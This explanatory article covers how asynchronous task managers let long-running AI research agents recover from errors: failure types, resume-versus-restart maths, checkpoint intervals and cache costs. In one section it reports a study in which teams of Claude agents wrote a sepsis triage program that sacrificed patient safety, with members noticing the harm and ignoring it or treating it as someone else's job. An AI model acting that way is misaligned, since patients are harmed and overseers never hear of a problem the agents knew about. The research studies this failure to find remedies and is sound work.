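# Asynchronous task managers for long-running AI agents: recovering from errors and resuming multi-step research

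## What a long research run is and what a task manager does for it

An asynchronous task manager is software that runs a long job to completion while the user does something else. It starts the job, records its progress, retries the parts that fail and notifies the user when the result is ready. AI companies build this software for research agents, programs in which a language model spends minutes, hours or days on one question. A job that long can involve hundreds of operations on many machines, and some of those operations will fail.

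### The parts of a run

A language model takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it judges the task complete. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software to run a search, open a web page, edit a file or make a payment. The model only writes the request. An ordinary program called the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Each model call and each tool call is one step, and a run is all the steps from the user's request to the final result.

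The model retains nothing between calls. If a decision at step 60 depends on something from step 12, the harness has to send that material again, and it can send only a limited amount of text in one call (the context window). This makes long runs awkward but also recoverable, because the plan, the results so far and the list of remaining work (together, the state of the run) are kept in ordinary storage outside the model. Anyone with that record can continue the run on a different machine, or even with a different model.

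For larger tasks, engineers split the work among several model instances. One, the planner, divides the question into parts and gives each part to a subagent, which has its own context window. Subagents can work at the same time, and the planner combines their findings.

In an invented example, a consultant asks an agent for a report comparing the rules on battery recycling in Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States. The run takes 120 steps. The planner spends 5 of them dividing up the task and gives each subagent one country, at 17 steps per country. Only three subagents run at a time, so the six countries take two rounds. One step orders a paid dataset on recycling volumes from a commercial database. The planner then uses 11 steps to compare the findings and write the report, and the last step emails it to the consultant's client. If every step takes a minute,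 the run lasts 52 minutes, since the subagents' steps overlap. Nearly all of the 120 steps only read or write text, and repeating one of them takes a little time and computing. But repeating the database order would charge a card twice, and repeating the email would send the client a second copy.

### Synchronous calls and asynchronous runs

An ordinary chatbot works synchronously. The user's device opens a connection, sends the question and keeps the connection open until the answer comes back. This is the simplest arrangement for an answer that takes ten seconds, and if something goes wrong, the user sees it at once and asks again. It would suit the battery report poorly, because the consultant would have to keep a laptop awake and online for 52 minutes and could lose the whole run if the signal dropped in minute 50.

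In an asynchronous run, the server accepts the request, returns a job identifier and lets the connection close while the work continues on the server. Later, the user's device uses the identifier to check the job's status (polling), or the server sends a notification when the job finishes.

A detached run, which continues after the user leaves, can fail at step 90 as easily as an attached one, but nobody is watching. The software has to detect the failure and decide how to respond, which is why the same component usually manages both detached runs and error recovery.

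### Google's account of Deep Research

The phrase "asynchronous task manager" comes from *Gemini Deep Research*, Google's description of a research agent it launched in December 2024. The user types a question and receives a research plan, which they can edit. The model then works through the plan by searching and browsing the web, decides which sub-tasks can run in parallel and which must wait for others, and writes a report. Google names three technical difficulties. One was training the model to plan over many steps. Another was the volume of text, which Google handled by combining a context window of one million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) with a searchable store.

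The remaining difficulty was that a typical task involved many model calls over several minutes, and Google did not want one failed call to restart the whole task. It therefore built what it calls a "novel asynchronous task manager", which keeps a "shared state" for the planner and the models that carry out the sub-tasks. Google says this lets the system recover from errors without restarting, and lets users switch off their computers and receive a notification when the report is done.

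Google has disclosed little else about the component. "Shared state" probably means a common record that the planner and the models working on sub-tasks both read and write, so that when one sub-task fails, the plan and the other results survive. Google does not specify what the record contains, how often the system saves it, or whether the manager responds to a failure by repeating the step, repeating the sub-task or asking the planner for another route. It also does not report how often failures occur or how often recovery works. Google has since revised the text to cover newer models but left the passage on the task manager unchanged.

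Selvan and Sridhar (2025), two members of the team, describe the problem more fully in a conference talk, *How Deep Research Works*. Gemini had been a synchronous chatbot, and they had to add an asynchronous feature to it. Runs lasted about five minutes, a limit they half-jokingly attributed to a shortage of chips. Even in that time, a run made many model calls and used several services of differing reliability, so failures were certain. They also expected future research agents to run for hours. Their solution, in outline, was to manage state well and recover effectively from errors.

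The talk also gives an example of why a task manager must save more than the original plan. A user asks how to win an athletic scholarship for shot put. The agent finds the qualifying standards for the top division of American college sport, and only then determines that it must look up the two lower divisions as well. This changes the list of remaining work partway through the run. A manager that had saved only the first plan could restart the agent, but could not restore what it had found or since decided to do.

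In *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025), an interview on the Latent Space podcast, Google's team described its system, which had no public name, as an asynchronous platform that keeps state and determines what to retry. The interview also covered older tools for the same kind of job, including Apache Airflow, Temporal and Amazon's Step Functions, which run multi-step programs and track their progress. With Step Functions, the programmer defines the graph of steps in advance, while a research agent chooses its steps as it goes. The team built its platform to be flexible enough for jobs that take hours or days and involve hundreds of model calls. It seems likely that the novelty Google claims lies in this flexibility, since saving progress so that a job can survive a failure was already standard practice.

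Outside developers have been able to start Deep Research runs from their own software since 11 December 2025, when Google announced the service in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025). Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* requires the developer's program to start each run asynchronously, in the background, and then poll for the result or receive a stream of updates. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* recommends the agent for work that can wait, "rather than low-latency chat".

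Developers also see some of the failures. A 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Deep Research Interactions stuck in in_progress after May 26 schema migration*, describes runs that never reached a final status of success or failure. They stopped after the user's input, on all three versions of the agent then available, even when the question was "What is 2+2?". This is one developer's complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but the failure it describes is peculiar to asynchronous work. A program that polls such a run gets the status "in progress" indefinitely.

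### The size of runs in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported that roughly 10,000 agents had worked on it for about 88 hours straight, around a thousand times as long as an early Deep Research run, which took about five minutes in 2024. OpenAI representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. That averages about $170,000 an hour, which gives some idea of what it would have cost to lose the work on the fourth day and start again.

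According to OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents, which the company had spread over several famous problems. Nearly 100 of them settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes only after that, and gave them the result to work from. The group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents at once, but not all of them can have worked on it for the full 88 hours. During the Navier–Stokes work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

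People stepped in at other points too. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. When a better-trained version of the model became available mid-run, they moved the agents to it, which is possible only if the state of the work is stored outside the model. The software managing the run therefore had to accept new instructions, new material and a new model from outside, as well as keep the job running.

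OpenAI reported nothing about agents that failed or had to restart, though some must have. If each agent's process had a 0.1% chance of failing in a given hour (an invented figure that may be too low), about ten in a group of 10,000 would fail every hour.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes in the same month was smaller and easier to divide. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story from October 2026, 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes and filed a report for human review. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) adds that the agents started from more than 200,000 known enzymes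 and processed about 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 per agent. The Navier–Stokes run used roughly ten million per agent, if the group of 10,000 did most of the writing.

The difference matters for recovery. Agents can examine separate enzymes without waiting for one another, so a crash need lose only one part of the search, which the manager can reassign to another agent. In the mathematical work, the agents exchanged messages and built on one another's results, so losing an intermediate result, or an error in it, could affect many agents at once.

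How much either effort depended on people is partly in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had described the same system in unpublished doctoral research, told CNN that there had probably been more human guidance than that. OpenAI openly says that it redirected its agents. Neither case quite matches that of the consultant, who asks a question, closes the laptop and comes back to a report.

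### Connections, crashes and mistakes

Three quite different things can go wrong in the consultant's run, and the word "error" covers all of them.

The connection can break, for example when the consultant's laptop goes to sleep or the link between the harness and a search service drops for a few seconds. The work already done is intact on the server, so the remedy is to reconnect and ask again.

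The worker, the process that executes the steps, can crash partway through a run, say at step 70, because its machine restarts or runs out of memory. Everything it held only in memory is lost. Another worker can take over if the first one saved its progress somewhere that survives the crash. Otherwise, the run starts again at step 1.

The model can also make a mistake. At step 30, the subagent for Japan finds a draft regulation and records it as law in force. No machine fails and no error message appears. The planner compares the draft with five real laws, and the client receives a report that is wrong about Japan. Selvan and Sridhar give a milder example from their tests, which they present as a difficulty of planning. An agent looking for the best roller coasters for children finds a list of the ten best roller coasters that doesn't mention whether they suit children. The software registers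 the search as a success, so the agent will keep looking only if the model notices the missing information.

Broken connections and crashed processes are old problems in computing, and tools such as Temporal exist to deal with them. These tools rest on the assumption that a step that finished without an error does not need to be redone. That used to be fairly safe, because a bug in ordinary code tends to produce the same wrong result from the same input, and a programmer can find it and fix it once. An agent, however, may misread the Japanese draft in one run and read it correctly in the next. Anthropic found with its own research system that agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts.

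The assumption matters because saved state preserves mistakes along with findings. If a worker crashes at step 70, a good task manager restores all the completed steps exactly, including the false note about Japan from step 30. Crash recovery treats the saved record as correct, so it doesn't fix the mistake. A person or program still has to check the record, find the step that went wrong and discard whatever depended on it.

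Google does not specify which of these errors it means by "graceful error recovery". The talk by Selvan and Sridhar suggests that it means service failures, in which case the task manager would deal with lost connections and crashes. Google describes a separate process for mistakes in content, in which the model makes several passes to look for inconsistencies in what it has gathered and criticise its own draft before the user sees the report.

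## Listing the ways a multi-step run fails

Designers will find it more useful to sort failures by their outward signs than by their causes. A task manager rarely has direct evidence of a cause, such as a broken connection, a crashed worker or a model mistake. It has an error code, a reply that never arrived, a step count that keeps rising or a result that looks normal. These signs determine whether ordinary software can catch the failure or someone has to build a special check for it.

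Failures can be sorted into four groups. Loud failures produce an error message or an obvious lack of response. Silent errors produce a wrong result that looks good. In a control failure, the run goes in circles or stops at the wrong time, even if each step is fine. Failures between agents appear only when someone compares the work of several subagents. One failure can also lead to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that meets a tool error, reasons badly while trying to recover and ends in an endless loop.

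### Loud failures

The table gives five loud failures, with instances from the consultant's report on battery recycling.

| Failure | In the battery run | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A German ministry's website does not answer | No reply before the harness's deadline | Try again after a pause, if repeating the step is safe |
| Rate limit | Three subagents search at once and exceed the search service's quota | The service refuses the request and gives the reason | Wait, then send requests more slowly |
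| Malformed arguments | The subagent for China sends a date in a format the search tool does not accept | An error that names the faulty field | Return the error to the model so that it can rewrite the call |
| Tool down | The commercial database is offline | Repeated connection errors | Stop calling it for a while, or use another source |
| Dead worker | A machine restarts at step 70 | The worker's regular "still running" signal stops | Another worker continues from the saved state |

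Retrying makes sense after a rate limit, which passes with time, but a malformed call will fail again if it is retried unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends combining retries with a circuit breaker, which temporarily blocks calls to a failing tool so that agents don't waste steps on it. Timeouts are harder to handle because the agent can't tell whether the action took place. A database may have accepted an order before its reply was lost, and a retry would then repeat the order. Crash recovery carries the same risk. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found that CrewAI, a popular agent framework, repeated completed actions after restoring a run, contrary to its documentation.

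Many developers build their harness on a framework, a ready-made library of the parts an agent needs, and inherit its bugs. In *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,773 issue reports on CrewAI and another framework, LangChain, from December 2023 to January 2026. They kept the 998 that maintainers had labelled as bugs and that passed a manual check, and two of the researchers assigned each one a cause and a symptom. Only 100 were crashes, and another 67 stopped the software from installing or starting. In 781 cases the system kept running but did something wrong, such as losing track of its state or coordinating its tools incorrectly. Seventeen were hangs, where the run stopped making progress without an error message. The Deep Research runs that stayed "in progress" forever looked much the same from outside.

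The figure of 781 is only a rough measure of silent errors, because the category covers almost any misbehaviour short of a crash and the sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed and reported. Still, the figure suggests that a task manager that reacts only to crashes will miss most framework bugs.

More than half of the bugs came from developers misusing the framework's functions or from updates that changed how those functions behaved. Fewer bugs affected what recovery depends on, with 53 involving errors in converting the run's state to and from a storable form and 30 involving memory that did not stay consistent over time. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026), which covers 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, adds two symptoms that also matter for recovery: steps that run in an unexpected order, and incomplete or incorrect traces (records of what a run did). If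 a manager rebuilds a run from an incorrect trace, it will continue from a false history. Better models won't remove these bugs because they are in ordinary code.

Other bugs appear only when a model's reply isn't what the code expected. In one LangChain report, a small model answered with a polite offer of help where the framework needed a structured instruction, and the framework stopped with a parsing error. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines reports of this kind. Crashes accounted for 37 of the 47 LangChain reports (79%) but only 2% of those from OpenAI's Codex. Across all four projects in the study, silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 reports, 56 of them about Codex. Finished products such as Codex may handle malformed replies better than toolkits such as LangChain do, although Google's Gemini-CLI, a finished product, had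 about the same share of crashes as CrewAI, a toolkit.

### Silent errors

A silent error produces none of the signs in the table. Suppose the agent orders the recycling dataset but picks the 2019 edition instead of the 2025 one. The database accepts the order, charges the card and returns a confirmation. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) mentions a similar case in which an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets a success message. The harness can catch such errors by comparing the confirmation with the plan or by reading the record back after changing it. The remedy is to reverse the action, here by requesting a refund, and then place the right order. Agents can't be relied on to do this alone. Without help, the best of the 12 models in *SecondChance* fully recovered from such errors only 16% of the time.

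Research runs can also fail in a less noticeable way, when the agent changes nothing in the world but writes down something false. For example, the subagent for Britain searches for penalties using too narrow a filter, gets no results and records that Britain has no penalties. The search ran without error, but the subagent drew the wrong conclusion from it. A program can look for negative claims whose only support is an empty result. It can also make "not found" and "does not exist" separate entries in the notes, and require a second search in different words before the agent may enter "does not exist".

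Old and incomplete pages cause similar problems. The subagent for Germany might read a copy of the law from before its last amendment, or the harness might cut a long statute at its length limit and lose the annex with the exemptions. The model can't detect the cut unless the harness marks it. These silent errors are among the easier ones to prevent, since ordinary code can attach the page's date and a note that text is missing, and the agent can then fetch the rest.

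The subagent for China can't open a ministry's PDF and, instead of reporting that, writes that the recycling target is 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists invented tool results among the symptoms of hallucination, the production of false statements by a model. The failure to open the PDF was visible when it happened, but the subagent's fluent sentence hides it. The harness can check for this by searching the tool results for the figure. If 40% appears in none of them, the harness can reject the note and send the step back, or have the subagent record a gap.

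Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, measured how common such errors are in research runs. They gave 465 questions from three public benchmarks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided every run into spans, stretches of work with a single local aim such as checking a source. Two language models proposed possible errors, and two human experts then reviewed the full record and decided which spans were errors. A span counted as an error only if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the route to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent later corrected did not count.

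By that standard, 67.7% of the runs contained at least one error, including 97.3% of those with a wrong final answer and 36.9% of those with a right one. These figures imply that about half the runs ended in a wrong answer. In one run, the agent's evidence didn't support its choice of essay title, but the title was correct, so the run would get full marks on a benchmark that grades only the answer.

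Errors were most common where the agent committed itself to a choice or an answer. Experts marked as errors 60.5% of the spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer, but only 2.9% of search and browsing spans. The definition of an error explains some of this difference, since a search rarely commits the agent to anything. The difference still suggests where checks would be most useful. In the battery run, a check when the subagent for Japan records a text as law in force is probably more useful than a check after each of its searches.

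Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs that contained them failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, such as searching among the wrong candidates, misreading a condition in the question or sticking to an early guess. One question asked for the total points in a snooker match that met a long list of conditions. The agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking them all. Later it needed the year the losing player turned professional but used the winner's. It then searched for information about the referee instead of looking for another match.

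All three models date from 2025 and have successors, so the rates may well have fallen. The 18 types of fault that the researchers identified should remain useful as a checklist after the percentages are out of date.

### Failures of control

A subagent can get stuck repeating itself even when every call succeeds. For example, the subagent for the United States searches for state laws, finds nothing useful, rewords the query slightly and gets the same pages again. The harness can detect this by comparing the latest calls and results with earlier ones to see whether they add new information. Repeated calls alone don't show that a subagent is stuck, because a program that polls a slow job every minute makes identical calls for good reason. The standard remedy is a hard limit on steps, after which the subagent has to return what it has or the planner has to try another route.

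A run that stops too early looks like a success. The same subagent reads the federal rules, decides they are enough and reports that it is done without opening any state laws. A designer can catch this by keeping the plan as a list of items outside the model and rejecting any "finished" message while an item is still open. A run can also go on too long, when the planner has a complete draft but keeps sending subagents for one more source and the client never gets the email. Time and money budgets will end such a run, but the manager should then deliver the draft, not just mark the run as failed.

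*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups loops, early stops and missed stops under control flow, separate from faults of reasoning and of action. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an older and larger study, gives some idea of how common they are. It collected 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent systems, mostly on programming and mathematics. Six experts, each spending more than 20 hours, first read 150 records without a fixed list of categories and derived 14 failure modes. Three annotators then refined the definitions until their labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. Measured against the experts' labels, it missed nearly a quarter of the failures, and about one in six of its own labels was wrong.

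The most common failure mode was repeating steps needlessly, at 15.7%. Failing to recognise that the task was complete made up 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. Together, these three control failures made up about a third of the total. The percentages for all 14 modes add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the runs. The mix varied between systems. OpenManus tended to repeat steps, while AppWorld often stopped early, perhaps because it had no predefined workflow to show when the work was complete.

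The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a few smaller models, which are now several generations old, so those rates are a poor basis for planning a system in late 2026.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough, because many of the failures come from how people organise the agents. As evidence, they improved ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company with agents as executives and programmers, without changing its model. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall aim of the task raised it by 15.6%. These results show that organisation matters for a given model, but they don't rule out that a stronger model would have avoided the same failures in the old arrangement.

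### Failures between agents

When a planner divides a question, it can assign the same work twice or leave some of it out. For example, the subagents for Japan and South Korea both spend several steps researching the treaty on shipments of hazardous waste. No subagent researches what happens to German batteries that go abroad, because the German subagent assumed the planner would handle it. Duplication shows up as near-identical searches in different subagents' logs. A gap leaves no log entry, so the only way to find it is to compare the combined findings with each part of the original question. Clear assignments prevent some duplication and some gaps, and a shared list of claimed topics also helps with duplication.

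It is worse when the planner accepts a subagent's error. The planner sees a summary that says "Japan: law in force", not the page with the word "draft" at the top. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability, in which the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantive evidence. In another of its cases, agents that criticised one another's answers put so much pressure on a dissenting minority that its correct view disappeared, so debate between agents isn't a dependable remedy. The planner is more likely to catch an error if each finding comes with its source and a quotation, so that it can open the page itself for the most important claims.

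Agents also fail to pass on information that other agents need. In one run that Cemri and colleagues describe, an agent managing a phone app did not tell its supervising agent what format usernames required. The supervising agent didn't ask, and the logins failed repeatedly. Withholding information in this way accounted for 0.85% of the failures, while proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounted for 6.8%.

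One respondent to the survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) wrote that coordination between agents caused bigger problems than individual tool failures. Several respondents reported coordination breakdowns, including circular dependencies, where each agent waits for another. This kind of deadlock looks like a hang from outside, and a retry won't break it, so the task manager has to track which agent is waiting for which.

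### Teams that check less than a single agent

Even capable agents with clear instructions may let an error through because each does only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same task to one agent and to a team running on the same model. The team's manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a separate coder.

The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

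Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The strongest model didn't always have the largest gap. On a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single model, or from the same team's results on another task.

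To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Team members who did notice a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people. Controlling for testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem removed 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where these three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

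The agents' reticence is partly a good thing. Developers train them to follow their assignments, and a coding agent that rewrote other modules without being asked could do a lot of damage.

Several obvious remedies did little. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task, but neither that nor mutual review was reliable, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also wasn't enough on the sepsis task. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It returned the sepsis teams to the level of a single agent on every model, though on the recommender the Opus 4.6 team still fell 8 points short. The specification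 alone hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own module.

In the battery run, each subagent is responsible for one country, and none is responsible for the whole report. The equivalent would be for the planner to define "law in force" at the start and assign one agent to check the finished comparison, with authority to reopen any country's findings. This extrapolates from the work of Srinivasan and colleagues, who studied software and consulting proposals, used only Claude models, and measured safety rather than factual accuracy. But the mechanism they describe, in which nobody tests the combined result, fits the case of the Japanese draft fairly well.

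### Tracing a failure to its cause

The same symptom can have several causes that need different remedies. If the subagent for the United States leaves out the state laws, the plan may have omitted them, the instruction may have dropped out of the context window, or the search tool may have returned nothing. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) allows its seven failure categories to overlap for this reason. If the model plans badly because it has forgotten a condition, it needs an explicit list of conditions rather than training on more examples of planning.

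*AgentRx* (2026) provides a checklist for diagnosing failures, based on 115 failed runs in which annotators had marked the critical step. Its questions cover whether the agent attempted a tool call at that step, whether it had received output relevant to the decision, and what it concluded from that output. The answers distinguish an unreachable tool, which the task manager can deal with, from a misread result, which it can't fix by retrying. *AgentDebug*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts failures by whether the fault lies in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the surrounding system. Its annotated failures come from simulated household chores, online shopping and general assistant questions. Its method identified the faulty step with 17% higher accuracy than the strongest alternative, and the method's feedback raised task success by 26%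 in relative terms.

For research runs, finding the original error is still hard. Wang and colleagues turned 1,000 of their runs into a test in which a model reads the record of a run and marks the spans that contain errors. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 found the first error in only 10% to 16% of the runs. In the snooker case, most of them flagged the confusion of winner and loser but missed that it came from choosing a match too early. The researchers' own method lists the agent's claims, checks each claim against the evidence in the record and traces where the agent reused that claim. It found the first error in 20% to 24% of runs.

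*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns against treating an automatic label as a definitive explanation, since several causes often interact. After a crash, the log usually shows the last completed step, but after a silent error the task manager may detect only that something earlier in the run is wrong.

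## Working out when resuming beats starting again

When a log shows the last completed step, the task manager can either resume the run from that step or discard the work and start again. Restarting is better for some runs because it requires no saved state or recovery code. Whether it repeats too much work depends on how many steps the run has and how often they fail.

### The cost of going back to step 1

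Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure sends the run back to the beginning. Let E(n) be the average number of steps the agent has to execute, repeats included, to get n successes in a row. It first needs n − 1 in a row, which takes E(n − 1) steps on average, and then it executes one more. If that step fails, which has probability 1 − p, the agent has the whole run ahead of it again. So

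If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure sends the agent back to the first step, then the expected number of step attempts needed to finish n steps is E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(n), which rearranges to E(n) = (E(n − 1) + 1) / p.

Since E(0) = 0, a run of one step costs 1/p, a run of two costs 1/p + 1/p², and each further step adds a higher power. The series adds up to

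E(n) = (p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p).

*Tools for the analysis of quantum protocols requiring state generation* (2023) gives the same formula for physicists who need several successes in a row. If the task manager saves every completed step, only the failed step has to be repeated after a failure. On average, each step then takes 1/p attempts, and a run of n steps takes n/p attempts.

The table shows both results for p = 0.99, a 1% chance of failure at each step.

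| Steps in the run | Chance of finishing without a failure | Average steps executed, restarting | Average steps executed, every step saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 120 | 30% | 234 | 121 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 15,120 | 505 |

Restarting adds almost no work to a 10-step run, but it nearly doubles the work for a 120-step run and multiplies it by 30 for a 500-step run. As a rule of thumb, a run long enough to expect one failure takes about 1.7 times as much work with restarts, and the work grows exponentially as runs get longer than that.

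A 1% failure rate isn't especially pessimistic. The monitoring company Datadog found that about one in twenty model requests failed in February 2026, according to *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026). If every step failed that often, the 120-step battery report would take about 9,400 steps if each failure meant starting again, and about 126 if every step were saved. Automatic retries can clear many of these failures before they interrupt the run, so the rate to use in the formula is probably much lower than one in twenty.

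A manager can get most of the benefit of resuming without saving every step. Suppose it saves the battery run only when the plan is ready and whenever a subagent finishes its country. It then repeats at most 17 steps after a failure, and at p = 0.99 the run takes about 131 steps on average, compared with 121 if it saves every step and 234 if it starts again after each failure.

Some runs also take far longer than the average. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) studies jobs that restart from the beginning after a failure. It proves that if job lengths have no upper limit, the total time always has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme delays are more common than under any exponential distribution. If job lengths and the gaps between failures are both exponentially distributed, the average total time is infinite when the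 average job is at least as long as the average gap. The proof assumes that every attempt repeats the identical job. An agent may find a shorter route the second time, which would weaken the result, but a manager that restarts runs still needs a limit on the number of attempts.

### How often to save

Saving takes time too, and a manager that saves too often can waste more time than it protects. The standard answer comes from J. W. Young, who in 1974 worked out the best interval between checkpoints for long computing jobs. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, counting only time when the job has to wait, and let λ be the failure rate, so that failures are 1/λ apart on average. With an interval of T between checkpoints, the job makes 1/(λT) saves per failure, at a cost of C each. The failure itself destroys half an interval of work on average. The time lost per failure is therefore

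C/(λT) + T/2,

plus the time to restore the job, which doesn't depend on T. This is smallest when T = √(2C/λ), which is Young's rule. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive it in this way and work through a case with one failure an hour and a save time of one second. The best interval is 1.41 minutes, or 85 seconds. Saving and repeated work then take up about 1.2% of the time each.

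The interval between saves doesn't have to be exact. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applied the rule to a real language-model training run on 504 GPUs, where failures came 56.2 hours apart on average and a save took 18 to 31.7 seconds. In the early phases the interval was about three times the optimum, and most of the loss came from repeated work. The operators later shortened it to 81.5 minutes, which was still 1.4 times the optimum, but the total loss was 1.82% of the time, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

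How often a manager should save an agent's progress depends on what it has to save. Suppose a research agent's steps each take a minute and fail 1% of the time, so failures are 100 minutes apart on average. The agent's state is text, and writing the latest result to a database might take a hundredth of a second. Young's rule then gives an interval of 11 seconds between saves, which is shorter than a step, so the manager should save after every step.

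A coding agent is different because it also changes files, installs packages and leaves programs running. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working only with text can go back by cutting off the end of its prompt history, but that doesn't bring back a deleted file. Restoring a coding agent takes a copy of the machine's disk and memory. The paper cites a figure from E2B, which rents out machines for agents, of about four seconds to save each gibibyte of memory. At that rate, an 8-gibibyte machine takes about 32 seconds to save. With the same failure rate as before, Young's rule then gives an interval of just over ten minutes between saves, or about ten steps.

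Better engineering can make checkpoints faster. Dong and colleagues found that only about 12% of a coding agent's process memory and 0.005% of its files changed between steps. By saving only the changes, their system reduced the work of a checkpoint to 10.83 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 seconds for two existing products on the same tasks. It does this work while the model generates its next response, so the agent doesn't have to wait. *Belayer* (2026), a system for training agents, uses the same pause but doesn't always save. It multiplies the time needed to regenerate the unsaved work by the estimated chance of losing it, and makes a checkpoint only if the result exceeds the delay that saving would cause.

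### What it costs an agent to resume

Young's rule assumes that restoring a job has a fixed cost. For an agent, the cost depends on how long the interruption lasts. The model has to process the run's whole history again before it can take the next step. This is normally cheap because model providers keep the processed form of a prompt for a while (a prompt cache) and, until it expires, charge much less for text that a new request repeats from the start of an earlier one.

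According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache lasts five minutes by default, and each request that uses it restarts the five minutes at no charge. For Claude Fable 5.2, as of December 2026, a million tokens cost $10 to write to this cache and $0.20 to read from it. If an agent's worker crashes after building up 200,000 tokens of history, rereading that history costs 4 cents if a replacement takes over within the five minutes and $2 if it takes over later. The five minutes start when a request begins, so a response that takes four minutes leaves one minute for recovery.

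Even with an expired cache, resuming should normally cost less than restarting. Suppose the agent took 100 steps to build up that history and generated 20,000 of the 200,000 tokens itself. Restarting along the same route would mean writing all 200,000 tokens to the cache again, for the same $2. It would also add 80 cents for the output, about $2 for rereading the growing history at each step, and another 100 minutes.

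Paying for a longer cache lifetime is poor value if its only purpose is to protect against crashes. Writing to Anthropic's one-hour cache costs $16 per million tokens, which adds $1.20 to every run of this size. The longer lifetime saves at most $1.96 after a single crash, and only if the interruption lasts between five minutes and an hour. OpenAI keeps caches for at least 30 minutes by default and offers 12 hours at twice the write price.

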